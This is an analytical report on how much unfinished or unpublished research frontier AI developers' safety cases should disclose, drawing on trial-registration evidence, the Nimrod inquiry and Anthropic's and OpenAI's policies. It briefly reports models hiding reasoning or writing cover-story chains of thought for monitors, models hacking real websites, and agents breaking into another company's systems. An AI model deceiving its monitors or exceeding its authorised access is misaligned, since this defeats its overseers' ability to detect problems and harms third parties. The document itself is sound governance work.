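# How much unpublished or ongoing research a frontier AI developer's safety case should disclose

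## What is a safety case, and what counts as unpublished or ongoing research?

A safety case is a document in which the maker or operator of a system argues, step by step and from evidence, that people can use it safely for a particular purpose. Nuclear operators, aircraft makers and defence contractors have written safety cases for decades, and since 2024 AI companies have begun to use them for their most capable models. These companies also hold a good deal of research that outsiders have never seen: finished results they have not released, studies still running, abandoned studies, and unresolved doubts. Some of this research bears on whether their models are safe, so the people who write, review and regulate safety cases have to decide how much of it to include and who should get to read it.

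Before safety cases, a manufacturer demonstrated that a plant or vehicle was safe by showing that it followed the design rules. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace the shift to safety cases to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics objected that rule-following gave developers little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The reader of a safety case assumes that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise. Usually the developer writes the case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether to go ahead. It is hard to prove that safety cases work better than rules. Buhl and colleagues concede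 that the empirical evidence is thin, though most practitioners consider the method effective.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A developer that wants to release a chatbot might claim that the model cannot help a person without laboratory training make a dangerous virus. This claim has the form of what Buhl and colleagues call an inability argument: the system is safe because it could not do serious harm even if it tried.

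The developer might break the claim into three smaller ones: that anyone making such a virus has to complete certain laboratory steps, that novices still fail at those steps with the model's help, and that the testers drew as much out of the model as a determined attacker would. Advice from biologists supports the first. A trial in which volunteers attempt the work with and without the model supports the second, and a report from red-teamers, people whose job is to try to misuse the model, supports the third. All three are key claims, meaning that the conclusion changes if any one of them fails. If the testers used clumsy prompts, for example, the volunteers' failures reflect the prompts more than the model.

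A safety case also needs an objective, which states what "safe enough" means, and a scope, which sets the conditions under which the argument holds. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, risk becomes unacceptable when the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 or more people reaches one in ten million. The scope includes a margin for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software around the model. The developer must write a new case once actual progress has used up that margin. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound.

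Arguments are the part that authors most easily skip. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published template for basing the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack directly on test evidence, without an argument connecting them. Without that argument, readers can't tell which missing studies could overturn the conclusion if their results were different. The findings that would undermine a claim also depend on its type. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes between claims that assert safety directly, claims that safety holds only under certain constraints, and claims about capability. One good demonstration that a model can do something is enough to refute a claim that it can't, whereas a claim that the model is safe while a filter is running is undermined if the filter turns out to have been off. Some formats also record doubts.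 The worked case for a coding agent in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes "defeaters", which are entries that describe what could undo a claim.

Inability arguments suit weaker models. Buhl and colleagues expected that developers of stronger models would have to argue that safeguards hold, or that the model will not use its abilities to cause catastrophe. Most of the eight main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) are already of this sort. They concern misalignment, which roughly means that a model works towards something a reasonable and fully informed person would object to. For instance, Anthropic claims that the expected harm from misalignment it knows about is low, and that severe and pervasive misalignment it does not know about is very unlikely.

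Feakins and colleagues make a more fundamental criticism of frontier AI safety cases, which they argue rely on the developer having examined the finished model and found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are one step among many. If they are right, undisclosed research should matter more in AI than in aerospace, because an undisclosed finding of a problem would undermine the main argument that the model is safe.

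### Neighbouring terms and documents

Buhl and colleagues use "frontier developer" to mean an organisation that designs and trains complete frontier AI systems, which excludes firms that build products on someone else's model. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or is inclined to do. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), internal deployment means that the company's own employees use a model for practical work. A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes out before its answer or action, which human or automated monitors can read for signs of trouble.

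Developers publish several documents that resemble safety cases. A system card describes a model and reports its test results, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) does for Claude Mythos Preview. A safety case must also argue that the evidence shows the model is safe enough, which a system card need not do. The two can overlap, however. In the card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) also gave a verdict on alignment risk, which it corrected after release from "low" to "very low" to match a later part of the document.

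A risk report is closer to a safety case. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) chose the name *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* because they were estimating the existing level of risk, not arguing that the company had reached a level fixed in advance. Risk reports can also cover more than one model. In February 2026, Anthropic assessed how much catastrophic risk its AI systems posed together. But the August report has numbered claims, sub-claims and a list of limitations under its own heading, so a reader can check it for missing research as they would a safety case.

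A developer that has signed the code of practice under the EU AI Act sends the European Commission's AI Office a model report before putting a model with "systemic risk" on the market. The report covers the model's dangers and safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out one process for assessing risk under both the EU act and California's frontier AI law. The process applies to covered models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models used internally, where the risk is that a model evades the company's oversight.

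### Six kinds of research

Research can be out of sight for quite different reasons, and the reason affects what one could fairly ask a developer to disclose.

The clearest kind of unpublished research is the *finished but unpublished result*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported from unnamed sources that the most advanced internal models had shown patterns of hiding their reasoning entirely, or of writing a "cover story" chain of thought to satisfy human monitors. We can't tell from an anonymous account how often this happened or under what conditions. Still, a developer that had such a finding would have evidence against any claim that its staff can detect problems by reading the chain of thought.

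*Interim results are* data that the developer has seen from a study before it ends. Suppose the virus trial will have 200 volunteers, and on release day, with results from 80, the group with the model is ahead. The difference may well disappear by the end, as early differences in small samples often do, but the developer knows about it and readers of its safety case do not.

In a *pending study*, nobody has seen any data yet, so the developer has only a question. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that when Anthropic published its August risk report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 and the UK's AI Security Institute. The essay rightly lists this as a caveat to Anthropic's claim that harm from known misalignment is low, because the transcripts could have added to what was known. An author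 can also openly build a case around evidence that does not exist yet. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* includes a coding-agent case meant to help decide whether to fund further work. Its conclusion is only that a case for deployment could be made once the controls are in place and the evidence meets its objectives.

Some research is pending only because a report stops collecting evidence before it is published. Anthropic's pilot report relied largely on evidence up to August 20, 2025, and was published on October 28. Its August 2026 report covers events up to July 15 and was published on August 14. A study that finishes between the two dates still counts as pending for that report, even if its results are available by the day of publication.

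A *stopped study* is harder to interpret. A developer might halt the virus trial because too few volunteers signed up or because the early results looked bad, and outsiders can't tell which. The company itself may have had both reasons.

*Null results and failed replications* are the next kind. A null result is a finding of no effect, and a replication fails when a second team repeats a study and does not get the original result. Null results are disappointing in most sciences, but a developer making an inability argument hopes for one, such as a finding that volunteers did no better with the model than without it. A repeat of the study in which volunteers used better prompts and did benefit from the model would weaken that argument. When the safety case relies on a safeguard, a null result counts against it. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse requests about viruses, then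 test it and find no change in how often it refuses.

The last category is *recognised doubts that no study yet addresses*. One limitation listed in Anthropic's August report is that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in circumstances narrow enough for training and testing to miss. A doubt of this kind has no data and perhaps no researcher assigned to it, so a register of studies would not contain it. Outsiders learn of it only if someone on the staff writes it down.

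### Knowing, discussing, publishing

Arguments about disclosure often treat three questions as one: whether the developer must know about a piece of research, whether the safety case must discuss it, and whether the public must see it. A developer may be required to know about research without having to discuss it in the safety case, or to discuss it there without having to make it public.

A developer can discuss only what it knows about. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against bioweapon requests were off for eleven months for a large body of contractor traffic. In its August report, the company lowered the safety verdict it had given itself in February. If the people preparing the February report did not know of the gap, a duty to discuss it would not have helped. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the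 commentator thezvi (2026) pointed to 141,006 occasions in an evaluation when a model had unintended internet access, including three incidents in which it hacked real websites. Anthropic did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review. The evidence was presumably in the company's logs all along, so the dispute in a case like this is over how hard a developer must look.

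A developer runs far more tests than any reader could use, so it needs a way to choose which ones to discuss. The usual filter is whether the research is *material*, meaning that it could change a reasonable reader's decision, though the exact legal test varies by field. The relevant reader is someone with a decision to make, such as a board weighing a release. Bad interim numbers from the virus trial would be material to that board because they bear on a key claim, while a finding about the model's spelling would not be. Even weak or unfinished research can be material if it could change what a careful reader does. The same finding can also be material to one case and irrelevant to another. For example, hidden reasoning matters much more to whether monitors would catch a model sabotaging its developer's work than to whether novices can make a virus.

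Some readers may see more of the research behind a safety case than others. Anthropic cut some text from the public version of its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), either because the text would increase the risk of misuse or because it was commercially sensitive and publishing it would bring no comparable benefit. The company's internal reviewers and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, saw the full text. Anthropic gave the same two reasons for redaction in its April 2026 risk update. Reviewers may also see research that appears in no version of the document. For the pilot, Bowman and colleagues gave both review teams evidence that was not in the report. METR had less evidence when it later reviewed one part of the August 2026 report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's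 internal version, which the public did not have, and did not see the files behind it.

AI has no settled rule that answers these questions for all six kinds of research. In October 2025, Bowman and colleagues described a full affirmative case about misalignment as "uncharted territory for the field" and knew of no complete example from another frontier developer. In September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* and was still writing the framework that would codify its practice. By November 18, 2026, it counted safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

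## Why does it matter if a safety case leaves research out?

A safety case can mislead even if every sentence in it is accurate. Readers judge the model by the results they see taken together, so their judgement can be badly wrong if the developer chose which results to show.

### Ten tests, five of them reported

Suppose a test comes out clean 90% of the time if a model is safe and 50% of the time if it isn't. A clean result is 1.8 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one (0.9 divided by 0.5), and a failure is five times as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one (0.5 divided by 0.1). If we run several such tests, we can multiply these ratios as long as the tests are independent, meaning that once we know whether the model is safe, one result doesn't affect how likely the others are.

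The developer reports five clean results. Each favours safety by 1.8 to 1, so together they favour it by about 19 to 1 (1.8⁵ ≈ 18.9). A reader who began 50% confident that the model is safe should now be about 95% confident.

But suppose the developer ran ten tests and left out the five that failed. Those failures favour danger by 3,125 to 1 (5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5). Combined with the clean results, the odds are about 165 to 1 in favour of danger, so the same reader should now put the chance that the model is safe at 0.6%.

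Real tests are rarely independent. Five tests that use the same clumsy prompt will tend to miss the same problem, so five clean results are usually weaker evidence than 19 to 1, and five failures weaker than 3,125 to 1. Even so, the omitted failures are much stronger evidence than the reported clean results, because a safe model seldom fails the test. A single failure could be enough to refute an argument that the model lacks a dangerous capability.

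### Tests that are still running

Now suppose the developer has five clean results and another five tests in progress, and nobody has seen any data from the second batch. Learning of the second batch should not, on average, make readers less confident, because their 95% confidence already allows for the chance that the model is unsafe and will fail some of the tests. If they expected the new results to lower their confidence, they should lower it now.

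| Failures among the five pending tests | Chance of this outcome | Confidence afterwards that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 99.7% |
| 1 | 32% | 97.5% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 82% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 0.6% |

The figures in the last column, weighted by the chance of each result, average 95%, the same as the reader's starting estimate. An honest mention of the unfinished tests gives the reader a sense of how far that estimate could still move. A board that wants at least 90% confidence before a release has it today, but there is about a 12% chance that it won't once the results are in. If the tests will finish in two weeks, the board may prefer to wait, but it can make that choice only if it knows about them.

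This reasoning only works if the developer knows nothing about the study except that it is running. If two of the five tests have come back and both failed, confidence should already be down to 43%. Calling the study "ongoing" would then be accurate but misleading, because it leaves out the two failures.

The reason for starting a study can also be evidence. Suppose staff open a special investigation whenever something looks odd, which happens with one in ten safe models and half of unsafe ones. Learning of an investigation is then as bad a sign as a failed test, and a reader who was 95% confident that the model is safe should drop to 79% before any results arrive. So a developer that mentions a pending study in its safety case should also explain why it began the study and whether anyone has looked at the data. Timing matters too, because a developer that expects bad news can publish its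 case just before the study ends.

### When readers can infer bad news from silence

A duty to disclose may be unnecessary, because readers could assume the worst about whatever a developer leaves out. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, about sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods. They assumed that a seller can keep quiet but can't lie.

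Suppose every developer has a safety score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely. If nobody publishes their score, readers assume that each developer scores 50, the average. Developers above 50 therefore gain by publishing. The silent developers then average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until only the developer with the worst score has no reason to publish, and readers can safely assume the worst of anyone who is silent.

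The argument fails if readers don't know whether a developer has a score to publish. Ronald Dye showed this in 1985 for investors who can't tell whether a company's managers have any private information. Suppose a quarter of developers never ran the test, and their models would have scored 50 on average. Developers with scores below 33 can stay silent and be mistaken for them. The silent group is then half developers with no score and half developers with hidden scores averaging about 17, so readers rate all of them at 33. A developer with a score of 20 does better by saying nothing, and the unravelling stops.

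Frontier AI is mostly closer to Dye's case. Outsiders can guess that a large developer has tested whether its model helps people make biological weapons, so they would notice if its safety case didn't mention the subject. But they can't notice that a developer has left out a strange finding from an experiment they never knew about.

Requiring developers to register each study when it starts fixes this problem. Readers can then distinguish a developer that never ran a test from one that ran it and said nothing, so Grossman and Milgrom's argument applies again. Regulators already require trial registration for medicines, and EU food law requires companies to give notice of certain studies. A register only works if the developer makes each entry before it knows the result and the entry records what the study will measure. The best evidence that both conditions matter comes from research on antidepressants.

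### Antidepressant trials

*Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) credits the psychologist Robert Rosenthal with naming the "file drawer problem" in 1979. Researchers publish positive results much more readily than negative ones, which skews the literature. The skew is hard to measure because someone has to find out what the unpublished results are.

In the United States, it is possible to check whether drug trials were published, because companies must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use in support of an application to market a drug. They must set out their methods in advance, then report the results those methods produce, with the raw data. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987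 and 2004, which covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients. They looked for a journal article matching each trial and wrote to the manufacturer when they couldn't find one.

The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published 37 of them. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Journals never published 22 of these, published 11 in a way that the researchers thought presented them as positive, and published only 3 as negative or questionable. A doctor who read the journals would have seen positive results for 94% of the published trials, while the FDA had judged 51% of all the trials positive.

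The omissions also made the drugs look more effective. Turner and colleagues measured the average benefit over placebo in standard deviations and found 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher than the 0.31 in the full FDA data. The unpublished trials alone showed a benefit of only 0.15. Antidepressants still beat placebo on the full record, so the omissions did not reverse the conclusion as they did in the invented example above. But they misled doctors about the size of the benefit, and a doctor weighing a modest benefit against side effects could well decide differently at 0.31 than at 0.41.

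Turner and colleagues could not determine whether companies and authors had failed to submit papers, whether editors had rejected them, or both. The answer matters for assigning blame, but the journals mislead the doctor either way.

The 11 trials that journals presented as positive show why a bare list of studies isn't enough. In each, the outcome the company had chosen in advance showed no significant benefit. Nine of the articles omitted that outcome, and two gave it less prominence than a more favourable result. Turner and colleagues could catch this only because the FDA held the original plans. A register entry that read "virus trial, 200 volunteers" would likewise let an AI developer decide afterwards which measurement counted.

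Later work suggests that the pattern is common. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* adds newer drugs, bringing the total to 105 trials. Of the 53 positive trials, 52 were published, compared with 25 of the 52 others. *Reporting bias in medical research* lists examples from 40 medical conditions, although examples alone can't establish how often the problem occurs.

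### Can a careful reader discount for selection?

Sceptics of a disclosure duty could reply that sensible readers already expect developers to show their best results and will discount those results. Dye's model partly supports this, because readers' estimate of 33 for silent developers is exactly right on average.

Readers who make the same assumption about every developer that reports no score will be wrong about nearly all of them. They will think too poorly of a developer that never ran the test, and far too well of one that is hiding a score of 5. Someone deciding whether to release a particular model needs to know whether its developer never ran the test or is hiding the result.

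Readers also need to know how much to discount the reported results, and the antidepressant data suggest they would get it wrong. The inflation ranged from 11% for one drug to 69% for another. A doctor who knew the average of 32% and marked down every drug accordingly would have underrated the least affected drug by about 16% and overrated the most affected by about 28%. But doctors had no good way to learn the average before someone examined the FDA's files.

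Readers had no reliable way to spot the gap from the published articles. Turner and colleagues note that many statistical tests for selective reporting exist, but none can reliably detect it or rule it out. One common check is a funnel plot, which compares small trials with large ones and looks lopsided when small disappointing trials are missing. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports no visible lopsidedness for any drug, even though the share of unpublished trials ranged from none for fluoxetine (Prozac) to 67% for bupropion. Even fluoxetine looked about a tenth less effective in the FDA data than in the journals, so counting missing trials would not have revealed the whole problem either.

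The discount may be even harder to set for AI, because many tests of a model are easy to repeat. In the example at the start of this section, a developer with a safe model needs between five and six tests on average to collect five clean results. A developer with an unsafe model needs ten, which may take an extra afternoon. If readers suspect that a developer would keep testing until it had five clean results and then report only those, they should give the results no weight, since either kind of developer could produce them. But a full discount also discards the evidence of honest developers, who therefore have good reason to want a way to prove that they reported everything.

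### The Nimrod safety case

The objection also assumes that readers are careful, but the readers of one well-known safety case did not check it, even though they had a professional duty to do so.

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The most likely cause was fuel that overflowed during mid-air refuelling and reached a very hot pipe. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published its findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

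The aircraft's safety case was drawn up between 2001 and 2005. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The two groups overlap, and H73, the hazard that destroyed XV230, was in both. For many of the open hazards, the company only vaguely recommended further work. In this report's terms, each of these hazards was a recognised doubt that no completed study had settled.

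According to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The ministry's team signed the work off without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ did so without reading any of them. The ministry's team later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and wrongly labelled one of them, H73, "Tolerable". BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its internal procedures, and apologised, in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009).

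Haddon-Cave's lesson from Nimrod was, if anything, that safety cases should be shorter. In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he complained of cases padded with impenetrable detail that gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in writing the Nimrod case, and very few of them knew that it existed. Its readers most needed a short, prominent statement of how many hazards were unresolved and which of them could bring down the aircraft. A developer that buried an alarming pending study on page 200 of a risk report would repeat the mistake, even though it had technically disclosed the study.

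The same speech describes many military safety cases as self-fulfilling prophecies, because their writers set out to argue that the equipment was safe and didn't ask what might make it unsafe. Everyone involved with the Nimrod case assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be "safe anyway". Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" to discourage this habit. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence and others considered risk cases and rejected them. The criticism has lasted, though, and ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, includes the Nimrod shortcomings as an appendix to its guide on safety cases.

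Feakins and colleagues describe an objection by the AI safety researcher Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is built from evidence about risk gathered throughout development. But they worry that current AI safety cases could turn into "paper safety", where the document serves only to confirm a decision the developer has already made.

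### Counter-evidence, defeaters and residual doubt

Safety engineers have developed several ways to make authors challenge their own safety cases. Defence Standard 00-56, which sets the Ministry of Defence's safety requirements for its suppliers, is known in the field for its emphasis on looking for counter-evidence, meaning evidence that weighs against a claim in the safety case. An author who must look for counter-evidence can't omit an unpublished result just because it doesn't help the argument, and has to include it and explain why the claim still holds.

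The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) distinguishes the safety case, which contains all of a project's safety information, from the shorter report that summarises it. A result too minor for the report can still belong in the safety case. If a project has to go ahead with incomplete information, the responsible official may attach "caveats", such as limits on how people can use the equipment. The official should then consider how to tell the people who need to know, how to enforce the limits, and whether several limits might interact and make the system less safe. An AI developer could handle a pending study similarly, for instance by restricting a model's access to laboratory protocols until the virus trial ends.

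Assurance 2.0, a method devised by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes doubt an explicit part of the safety case. Authors argue for a claim, search for defeaters that could overturn it, and then assess the remaining doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tries the method on part of a published template for an inability argument about cyber risk.

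The fragment they examined had seven components. They found that a developer would need to be 99.3% confident in each one to be 95% confident in the overall claim, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. They doubt that developers can reach such confidence, particularly when a component depends on a judgement about the future.

With these numbers, a single undisclosed problem could greatly reduce confidence in the whole claim. If a developer holds an unpublished result that should reduce confidence in one component from 99.3% to 90%, confidence in the whole claim should fall from 95% to 86%. This calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the claim fails if any one of them does. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer might do better with several separate arguments for the same claim, in which case a single bad result would probably do less damage.

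They also recommend that developers bring in outside challengers to look for flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. Outsiders can think of many defeaters (reasons the safety argument might fail) unaided, such as the possibility that the testers' prompts weren't good enough. But they can't ask about a study the developer stopped if nobody told them it existed, so the method depends on how much of the research record the developer lets them see.

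Barrett and colleagues suggest prioritizing defeaters by how much they would reduce confidence in the argument or break its logic, how likely they are to hold up, and how much work it would take to resolve them. A developer could use most of these criteria to decide which pending studies to discuss in the safety case. A study with a fair chance of overturning a key claim should rank near the top.

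Some doubts never become a study or even a precise objection. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposes that the decision-maker should write down what they do not understand about the system and whether it matters. It also treats unease as a possible sign of a defeater that nobody has yet put into words. The team tried the approach on a fictional robotics company and designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding, but has not yet given those tests to anyone.

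## What do frontier developers disclose now, and what stays inside?

A frontier developer's own policy largely determines whether outsiders learn of its doubts and unfinished studies. Several companies have published voluntary policies on severe risks from their models. Anthropic's covers evidence in enough detail for us to check it against the six kinds of research.

### Anthropic's rules for risk reports

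Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, five weeks before the company published its August risk report. Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. For each model covered, it promises to give the results of its capability and alignment tests and describe its safeguards and how well they work. It also promises to include, "as appropriate", other evidence it considered, and any other considerations "material to our risk analysis".

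The rules for risk reports don't mention unfinished, stopped or unpublished studies by name. Whether Anthropic must include one depends on this general wording.

| Kind of research | Closest rule in the policy | When Anthropic would have to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Finished but unpublished result | Give test results and other evidence considered | If it is a test of a covered model, or the authors considered it and thought it appropriate |
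| Interim result | Give other evidence considered | If the authors looked at the data and thought it appropriate |
| Pending study | Outline plans for monitoring and reducing risk | Perhaps as part of a general plan |
| Stopped study | Give anything else material to the analysis | If the authors judged it material |
| Null result or failed replication | Give test results | As for other finished results |
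| Doubt that no study addresses | Discuss how well safeguards work; give anything else material | If the authors judged it material |

Suppose Anthropic ran the virus trial. Once the trial finished, its results would clearly belong in the report. If it were still running and the early results looked bad, the authors would have to disclose them only if they had considered them and thought them worth including. Anthropic also promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk and sharing what it finds. A strict reader could take this as a duty to check on running trials, but the promise is so general that an outsider could hardly show that the company had broken it.

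At Anthropic, staff comment on the draft assessment, pointing out weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate. The staff comments go to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic doesn't promise to publish these comments, so the people in charge may know of weaknesses in the report that public readers don't.

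Timing creates another gap. Since version 3.4, Anthropic can stop collecting evidence up to 30 days before it publishes a report. It says this makes it easier to write a thorough report, because staff don't have to include very recent changes at short notice. Between regular reports, the company must publish an analysis only when it releases a significantly more capable model or decides that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. A bad new result about a model it has already analysed triggers neither rule. If Anthropic had received such a result on July 16, 2026, the day after the August report's cut-off, it could have waited up to seven months to disclose it, until the next report, due by mid-February 2027.

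In practice, Anthropic has sometimes disclosed problems much sooner. On July 30 it reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A month later, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it was still analysing those incidents and a fourth that the UK's AI Security Institute had reported. It disclosed this unfinished work in a blog post, and none of its rules for risk reports required it to.

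Anthropic may redact the public version for legal, intellectual property, public safety, privacy or other reasons. It must mark each redaction and tries to explain it briefly. Version 3.4 also requires Anthropic to share the full text with at least 200 staff, rather than with everyone who has regular clearance, as before. Anthropic explained that some information could be material to its risk assessment but too sensitive to share widely inside the company.

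### OpenAI and the other developers

Under OpenAI's main voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI also promised that for major releases it would publish the scope of its testing, its capability results, its reasons for releasing the model and any other decisive context. "Decisive" is a narrower test than "material". If the board hesitated for a week over bad interim results but then went ahead, those results would be material, but OpenAI could reasonably say they were not decisive.

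OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also lists "research categories", which are dangers for which the company was still working out how harm might happen and how to test for it. They include autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. A reader of an OpenAI safety case could use the list to spot weak points, though it gives no individual studies or findings.

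In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The following month, OpenAI said it would rewrite its safety framework with stricter safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

OpenAI's September guidelines on safety cases cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. They don't apply to the use of a finished model inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. One recommendation relevant to missing research is that developers should store transcripts of their agents' work in a form that nobody can alter, so that investigators can rely on them later. This would stop evidence from disappearing, but a developer could follow the advice without ever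 showing the transcripts to anyone outside the company.

By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to staff use, and another before public release. It also required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. These steps should give the company's decision-makers more information, and they will also increase the amount of research that someone must decide whether to disclose.

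Other developers have made looser promises. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework provides for a safety case review before the release of a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. Meta said in its February 2025 framework that it would keep sharing information through model cards and research papers, and xAI reserved the right in August 2025 to redact what it published. Each company could include or omit a pending study without breaking these promises. METR's survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that policies tend to share promises about how thoroughly and how often to test models, when to halt development and who oversees compliance, but does not list disclosure of unfinished research as a common element.

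### What developers wrote about open questions in 2026

Anthropic disclosed more about open questions in its 2026 documents than its policy requires. When it published a report in February on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) said that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, and that the judgement had become more subjective than the company would like. Disclosing this uncertainty is useful because it lets readers see how much of the conclusion rests on staff opinion.

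Small details about a study can matter as much as the study itself. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. Three days later, it revised the text to make clear that red-teamers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system. A reader of the first version could have thought the red-teaming covered the other components too.

The August risk report discloses the most. Besides its worry about context-dependent misalignment, Anthropic lists three limitations: its models may be better at acting covertly than it believes, their abilities or inclinations may change suddenly as models grow, and they may recognise tests more often than it believes. According to thezvi, the company also says that if it is wrong about covert abilities, many of its other claims fail too. This helps readers see that a pending study of covert abilities would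 matter far more than most.

Anthropic also volunteered results about "Model 2", an internal model that it had no plans to release. Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on a test of how far a model could substitute for the company's researchers. But The Next Web notes that Model 2 had not been through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a release. Readers therefore had some evidence that it was more capable than the public models, with less safety evidence than a release usually provides.

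The report's account of the missing bioweapon filters is an example of fuller disclosure. About 50,000 people could use the unfiltered models, and the fault that switched off the filters also switched off the logging of suspicious requests. Anthropic later used another of its models to search every message people had sent. That model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and most of the rest from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

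Because Anthropic described its method, readers can see the weakness in its finding of no misuse. Staff read 92 conversations out of about 133 million exchanges, so the finding depends almost entirely on how well the searching model detected dangerous exchanges. Anthropic also concluded that other, similar problems it didn't know about were now more likely. A one-line statement that an investigation had found no misuse would have been accurate, but it would have left out both points.

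In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because the hacking incidents had made it less certain, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Anthropic cited the same uncertainty in its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A developer can therefore adjust its conclusion before an investigation is over, which is more useful to a board than only listing the unresolved matter as a caveat.

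Anthropic also checked for omissions by giving a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asking whether the draft misrepresented, left out or over-redacted anything Anthropic knew. The 24-minute review called the section on misalignment candid and largely faithful. Its three criticisms were that one part was more reassuring than the full record supported, that a mechanism meant to keep certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that Anthropic had removed one of the most informative incidents about the model's alignment when it could have published a less specific version.

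Anthropic printed the criticisms and called them fair. It said that with more time it would have been worthwhile to address the first two in more detail, but it published without doing so. A 24-minute review of Claude models by a Claude model is weak evidence that nothing else is missing. The criticisms it did make deserve more weight, because they went against the company that built the reviewer. The public knows from them that an important incident exists, but has no way to judge how much it should change people's minds.

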